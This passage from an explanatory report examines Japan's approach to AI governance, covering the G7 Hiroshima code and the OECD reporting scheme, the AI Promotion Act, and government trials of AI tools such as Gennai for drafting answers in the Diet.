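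The code has no regulator and no penalties. In their statement (2023), the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to it and promised to review the texts as necessary, but they made nobody responsible for checking whether developers followed it. In 2024, under Italy's chairmanship, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor compliance (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire for a reporting scheme that summer, and the OECD opened the scheme on 7 February 2025.

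Participating organisations answer questions on subjects such as risk identification, security, transparency and safety research. The OECD publishes the answers without first reviewing or verifying them, and encourages organisations to update them every year. Participants can appear under a Hiroshima AI Process "brand", which is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

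Nineteen organisations reported in the first round in April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large Japanese companies and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. By the end of November 2026 the OECD's site listed 60 reports, 35 of them published that October and November.

| Country | Reports published in October–November 2026 |
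|---|---|
| France | 10 |
| Japan | 8 |
| United States | 7 |
| Canada | 4 |
| South Korea | 2 |
| Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania | 1 each |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reported again. The site listed no report under the name of Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer, and none from Britain or Italy, though both belong to the G7.

Much of the growth came from smaller companies that use AI or build applications with it. The OECD designed version 2.0 of the scheme, launched on 28 May 2026, partly to attract them. According to the OECD (2026), it has a simpler questionnaire and separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, but fewer than half had a 2026 report on the site by the end of November. Those without one, including Amazon, SoftBank and the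 French developer Mistral, may still report, because the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

### Does a voluntary code change anything?

CAIDP, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the Hiroshima process but urged the G7 in June 2025 to turn its principles into enforceable law. It argued that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. The pattern of reporting supports a related objection that developers unwilling to answer the questions can choose not to take part.

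The quality of the reports is another problem. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how large companies respond to AI risks, reports that reviewers found the first-round answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and difficult to compare or verify. It also notes that a company could describe its risk management system without naming any of its risks or the measures it takes against them. Version 2.0 improved on the first round, according to the paper.

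Ayako Takemi, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo who has advised the Japanese government, defends the slow approach in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*. She argues that questionnaires, consultations and meetings gave participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices, which summit declarations alone rarely achieve. The first reports also produced lessons for version 2.0. Japan has extended the discussion well beyond the G7. Kishida launched a Friends Group for the process in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, according to his video message to the AI Seoul Summit (2024). By March 2026 the group had 66 members, and 190 people from 35 countries and regions attended its meeting in Tokyo.

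Takemi makes a good argument for continuing the talks, and a binding treaty among 66 governments would have been much harder to get. But her evidence consists of meetings and documents, while the critics' complaint is about what developers do. To answer it, she would need an example of a company delaying a release or adding a safeguard because of the code. The OECD found that many of the reporting organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to a press release that EACCNY reposted as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. But that finding relies on the companies' own accounts, and they might have done the same without the code.

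The process has arguably done more for governments that want their rules to be compatible. In 2026 the Friends Group planned to study how the reporting scheme could work alongside national frameworks, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*. The ministry's partners in the study are Singapore's media and technology regulator and, again, Fayston Preparatory School.

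### Japan's own rules

At home, the government first turned the Hiroshima texts into more non-binding guidance. In April 2024 it merged its older guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, which follow the code of conduct. It had set up an AI Safety Institute that February to work on evaluating AI systems. The institute signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, according to Japan AISI's *活動(International)*.

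For a few months in 2024, binding rules looked likely. In February the LDP's AI project team outlined a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to notify the government and report to it. In May the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team also recommended new regulation of large foundation models. CSIS interprets the LDP outline as an attempt to avoid criticism for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world, and doubts that the team was mainly worried about harm in Japan. On this interpretation, the outline was another case of Japan aligning itself with Europe and America.

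If that is right, Japan's enthusiasm for regulation depended on other countries', and theirs soon faded. Donald Trump won the American election in November 2024 and repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. European leaders began to worry that their rules would stifle innovation. In Japan, the LDP and its coalition partner lost their majority in the lower house in October 2024, which made any ambitious bill harder to pass. On 4 February 2025 a government study group published an interim report that proposed relying on existing laws and voluntary measures, according to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. The group rejected regulating models by size and recommended that any future rules be based on actual risks.

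The Chinese model DeepSeek soon tested this policy. Members of the Diet objected that it described the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, as Chinese territory. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba replied that the government was preparing legislation under which it would first issue guidance and take stronger measures if that was not enough. Officials warned ministries that DeepSeek stored its data in China but did not restrict companies from using it. Many companies welcomed a cheap model they could adapt.

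The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The law mainly encourages AI research and use, and contains no new prohibitions or penalties. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters in the government and sets out the responsibilities of companies and others. The government must develop guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance. CSIS questioned whether the government had enough staff with AI expertise to carry out even these tasks, since most of that expertise was in two ministries.

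The act also provides for a national AI Basic Plan. The cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The prime minister by then was Sanae Takaichi, who had attended the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council in 2023 as minister for science and technology policy. She had warned then that many Japanese industries could lose their competitiveness because of weakness in AI research.

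The LDP published its *AI White Paper 2.0* in May 2026. By June, the Cabinet Office had drafted a revision of the Basic Plan, which included the wider rollout of Gennai.

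## Has AI since been used to prepare questions and answers in the Diet?

On 11 April 2023, about two weeks after Nakatani's question, Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister of economy, trade and industry, supported the active use of ChatGPT. By 21 April he was more cautious, saying that AI could be a powerful tool but that "it is the job of humans to come up with the final answers". The Japan News reported this as part of a debate about whether officials should use ChatGPT to prepare answers for the Diet. That day Nishimura also listed leaks of confidential information among the concerns about generative AI, according to his ministry's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023).

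The idea of using AI to prepare Diet questions and answers is older than ChatGPT. GovInsider's *Japan trials AI for parliament use* describes an earlier government trial that was to start by feeding an AI system five years of Diet summaries. That trial seems to have produced little. The government has since built a system that drafts answers, and officials began testing it on 30 October 2026.

### Why officials wanted help

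Advance notice of questions gives officials time to prepare, but much of that time falls at night. The Cabinet Secretariat surveyed the central ministries in November and December 2022. On average, officials could not start on the last answer until 7:54 p.m. on the working day before a committee met, and they finished the whole set at 2:56 a.m. The Cabinet Secretariat has repeated the survey several times.

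| Diet session | Last answer could be started | All answers finished | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 7:54 p.m. | 2:56 a.m. | 7 h 2 min |
| Early 2023 | 6:26 p.m. | 1:42 a.m. | 7 h 16 min |
| Autumn 2023 | 6:26 p.m. | 1:31 a.m. | 7 h 5 min |
| 2024 | 6:18 p.m. | 12:48 a.m. | 6 h 30 min |
| February–March 2025 | 6:32 p.m. | 1:48 a.m. | 7 h 16 min |

Officials finished 68 minutes earlier in 2025 than in autumn 2022, but only because they could start 82 minutes earlier, and the work itself took slightly longer. The comparison is rough because the 2025 survey covered only the weeks when the budget committees were sitting.

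AI could shorten some of those seven hours, depending on how much of the time officials spend writing and how much they spend waiting for approval. Under the economy ministry's internal targets, the minister's secretariat should approve the answers within an hour and a half after the ministry hands out the questions, the minister's own secretaries should approve them within three hours, and the finished text should be ready within four. A faster first draft would not shorten the later approvals.

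Diet members get much of the blame for the late nights, not always fairly. In early 2025 they submitted only 96 of 2,358 notices after 6 p.m. on the day before the committee met, and 55 of those were for meetings that had only been scheduled that day. The parties once had a deadline of noon two days before the meeting. In 2014 they replaced it with a promise to give notice "promptly" because, according to a CDP memo of November 2025, committees were often called only a day ahead.

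An informal group of civil servants argued in August 2023 that Diet work was a major reason young officials were resigning. None of its six proposals involved AI. The group wanted the Diet to set committee dates earlier, reconsider having every minister attend the budget committee, and stop using fax machines. These changes would cost little and carry no risk of invented facts. However, they need the parties' agreement, while the government can introduce software on its own.

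### The objections

Shinji Hirai, the governor of Tottori prefecture, made the most sweeping objection. On 20 April 2023 he said that if a machine's words became the prefecture's policy and its answers to the assembly, "it means we'll have abandoned democracy". Tottori had blocked ChatGPT on its office computers, and Hirai wanted staff to gather information for themselves.

The city of Yokosuka began its ChatGPT trial on the same day. It barred staff from entering confidential or personal information, and chose settings that stopped outsiders from reusing what they typed. Yokosuka's concerns were mostly different from Tottori's, so the two were less opposed than they look. Yokosuka's public relations staff were asking for catchphrases to promote the city's welfare work, which posed little threat to democracy. Fujioka, a city in Gunma prefecture, came closer to what Hirai feared, with plans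 for a trial in May that would explore using ChatGPT to form policy and prepare answers for the city council.

One reply to Hirai is that politicians already read out words that officials write for them. Kishida did so on 29 March and was still answerable for what he said. If that practice is compatible with democracy, officials using AI to help with the first draft probably is too.

The reply is weaker on the question of responsibility inside the ministry. An official drafting an answer often has to find out the ministry's position, and sometimes the ministry has to decide on one in order to answer. A language model can produce a smooth answer before anyone has made that decision. If a tired official then approves it, the ministry has a policy that nobody chose. This is the best argument for Hirai's remark, which was about policy as well as answers.

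Accuracy is another weak point. Officials make mistakes too, but a colleague can ask them where a figure came from. After ChatGPT mistook Taro Kono for the prime minister, he warned in May 2023 that "you need to be careful", according to the South China Morning Post's *He's the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*. An error in a Diet answer lasts longer than most because it goes into the minutes and can be repeated in later answers.

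Keeping answers consistent with past ones is the one task a machine might do better than people, because it can search decades of minutes in seconds and no official can remember them all. But it is harder to tell whether the government still stands by an old answer than to find it.

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio University, warned that "AI could effectively take over legislative power". Taken literally, this is far-fetched, since members still vote on every bill, but a more modest version of the warning deserves attention. Answers given in the Diet influence how people understand the law, as when an official told Yamada which uses of a database Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act does not protect. If AI wrote both the questions and the answers, and the people reading them out added little, the Diet would pass laws without examining them properly.

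David Karpf of George Washington University was more relaxed, calling generative AI a "cliche generator" and adding that "most of what we do in politics is also cliche generation", according to The Star. This description fits Kishida's and ChatGPT's assurances about listening to opinions well, but not other Diet answers, particularly on diplomacy, where a small change of wording can signal a change of policy.

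### An experiment with North Korea

In *Applying Generative AI to Drafting of Governmental Answers for Debate* (2024), Takeo Harada tested AI on drafting government answers to Diet questions. Harada had been in charge of North Korean affairs in Japan's diplomatic service from January 2003 to March 2005. He used LangChain, a toolkit for linking language models to other software, to connect GPT-3.5 to the searchable database of Diet minutes. He then gave the system questions that members had asked about North Korea in those years and compared its answers with the government's actual answers.

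The two sets of answers were not very similar. Harada compared them using BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context and gives identical texts a score of 1. The scores stayed below 0.7. Human evaluation also showed that the system could not express the nuances such answers need. Harada attributed this weakness partly to the way generative AI works and concluded that it limited the possible efficiency gains, especially in diplomacy.

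The human evaluation is more useful than the BERTScore of 0.7, which is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the score for two experienced diplomats answering the same question separately. A good answer could also differ from the one the government gave. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and by August 2026 the government's own AI platform offered Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, so we can't tell much from the experiment about how well AI could write these answers today. It does show that diplomacy is a harder test than the pandemic bill was.

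### From searching to drafting

The first tool that officials received was an app that searches past Diet answers but does not write new ones. Gennai, the government's AI platform, has included the app since its early months in 2025, when only the Digital Agency's staff could use it. An official types a question in ordinary language, and the app picks out keywords, adds related terms, and searches the Diet minutes with various combinations of them. It then ranks the exchanges it finds by relevance, with scores such as "90%", and summarises them.

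The Digital Agency gives the example of an official who asks whether a baby's identity card needs a photograph. The app also searches for "under one year old", finds the relevant exchanges, and reports that only children under one are exempt. The official still has to write the answer. The worst likely failure is a missed exchange or a misleading summary, though officials can check the summary against the minutes.

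In a Digital Agency survey in summer 2025, staff said they liked that results came with links and dates. One complained that the Diet sometimes took more than a month to put minutes online, so the app could miss the most recent answers, which are often the ones a minister most needs to match. About 950 of the agency's 1,200 or so employees used Gennai between May and July 2025, more than 65,000 times in total, but half of its section chiefs had not used it. These figures cover every app on the platform, from translation to image generation, so they do not show how much Gennai was used for Diet work.

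In April 2026 Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, told the upper house's budget committee that the government would go further and use AI to help draft the answers. "I want to be among the first to use it," he said, according to Jiji Press. NTT Docomo Business, a telecommunications company, has been developing the drafting app. The Digital Agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries to evaluate it, and 39 younger officials tried a prototype at workshops in July.

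The drafting app covers most of the work between receiving a question and sending an answer for approval. It analyses the question, looks for supporting material in past minutes and the official's own files, and drafts an answer that follows a given line. It also predicts follow-up questions and checks for contradictions, as described in 日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026). If the official must choose the line first, that requirement partly addresses the worry about policies nobody chose.

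Using AI to predict follow-up questions might save less time than it appears to. Officials already prepare answers to questions that members may never ask. In the 2022 survey, the number of answers they prepared had almost no relation to how long the member had to speak. A system that can suggest ten more possible questions in a minute could easily give officials more answers to prepare.

The agency is testing the prototype during the autumn 2026 Diet session and plans a full launch in January 2027, according to AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026). The agency warns users that the app may produce plausible falsehoods. The often-quoted figure of 180,000 is the number of officials the government intends to cover, not the number drafting answers with AI. About 100,000 had access to Gennai in late May 2026, according to AiSeek's *政府AI「源内」、約18万人を対象に大規模実証を開始* (2026).

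Officials will still finalise the answers, and the agency has said that it will not delegate judgment to AI, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*. Nishimura took the same position in April 2023. The position is sensible, but officials will most want the help at one in the morning, when they are likely to be worst at checking the drafts. The Cabinet Secretariat intends to continue its surveys, which should show whether officials finish any earlier, but it will be much harder to measure whether they check the drafts properly.

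The government has dealt more convincingly with the fear of leaks. Officials may enter moderately sensitive information into Gennai, subject to their ministry's rules. The Digital Agency says the data stays in Japan and that its contracts forbid model developers from training on it. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* that the agency published safety standards for Gennai on 20 October 2026. In its draft principles from August, the agency told officials not to give AI any task they lack the skill to do themselves, and told junior staff to master the basics. That may be hard if the app takes over the searching and first drafts that have presumably taught junior staff those basics.

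### What about the members?

It is unclear whether Nakatani or any other member has repeated the March 2023 comparison. Members may well use AI to prepare their questions without mentioning it. Some members want the Diet to use AI openly. A cross-party study group on AI and democracy, founded in October 2025, published proposals for reforming the Diet on 7 July 2026. Nakatani is not among the group's 18 listed members.

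Several people on the list played a part in the events of 2023. Masaaki Taira, who chaired the LDP's AI project team, leads the group together with Takahiro Anno. Anno imitated Kishida's voice with AI in May 2023 and now sits in the Diet for a small party called Team Mirai. Akihisa Shiozaki is the group's secretary general.

The study group wants members and Diet staff to have access to Gennai or to the Diet's own AI system. Staff could use it to summarise documents, check the wording of bills and prepare likely questions and answers. The group also calls for guidelines, including a final human check, and for attention to accuracy, confidentiality and political neutrality. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Diet had no such rules in July 2026.

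The choice between Gennai and a separate system matters because the Digital Agency, which is part of the government, runs Gennai. An opposition member using it would be drafting hostile questions on a platform run by the people who have to answer them, and would want firm guarantees that nobody there could read the drafts. A separate system would cost more but largely avoid this problem.

For now the government has the advantage, because its officials have an app built for preparing answers. Members can use commercial chatbots in their offices, but probably not while questioning a minister, since the study group had to ask for members to be allowed online in committee.
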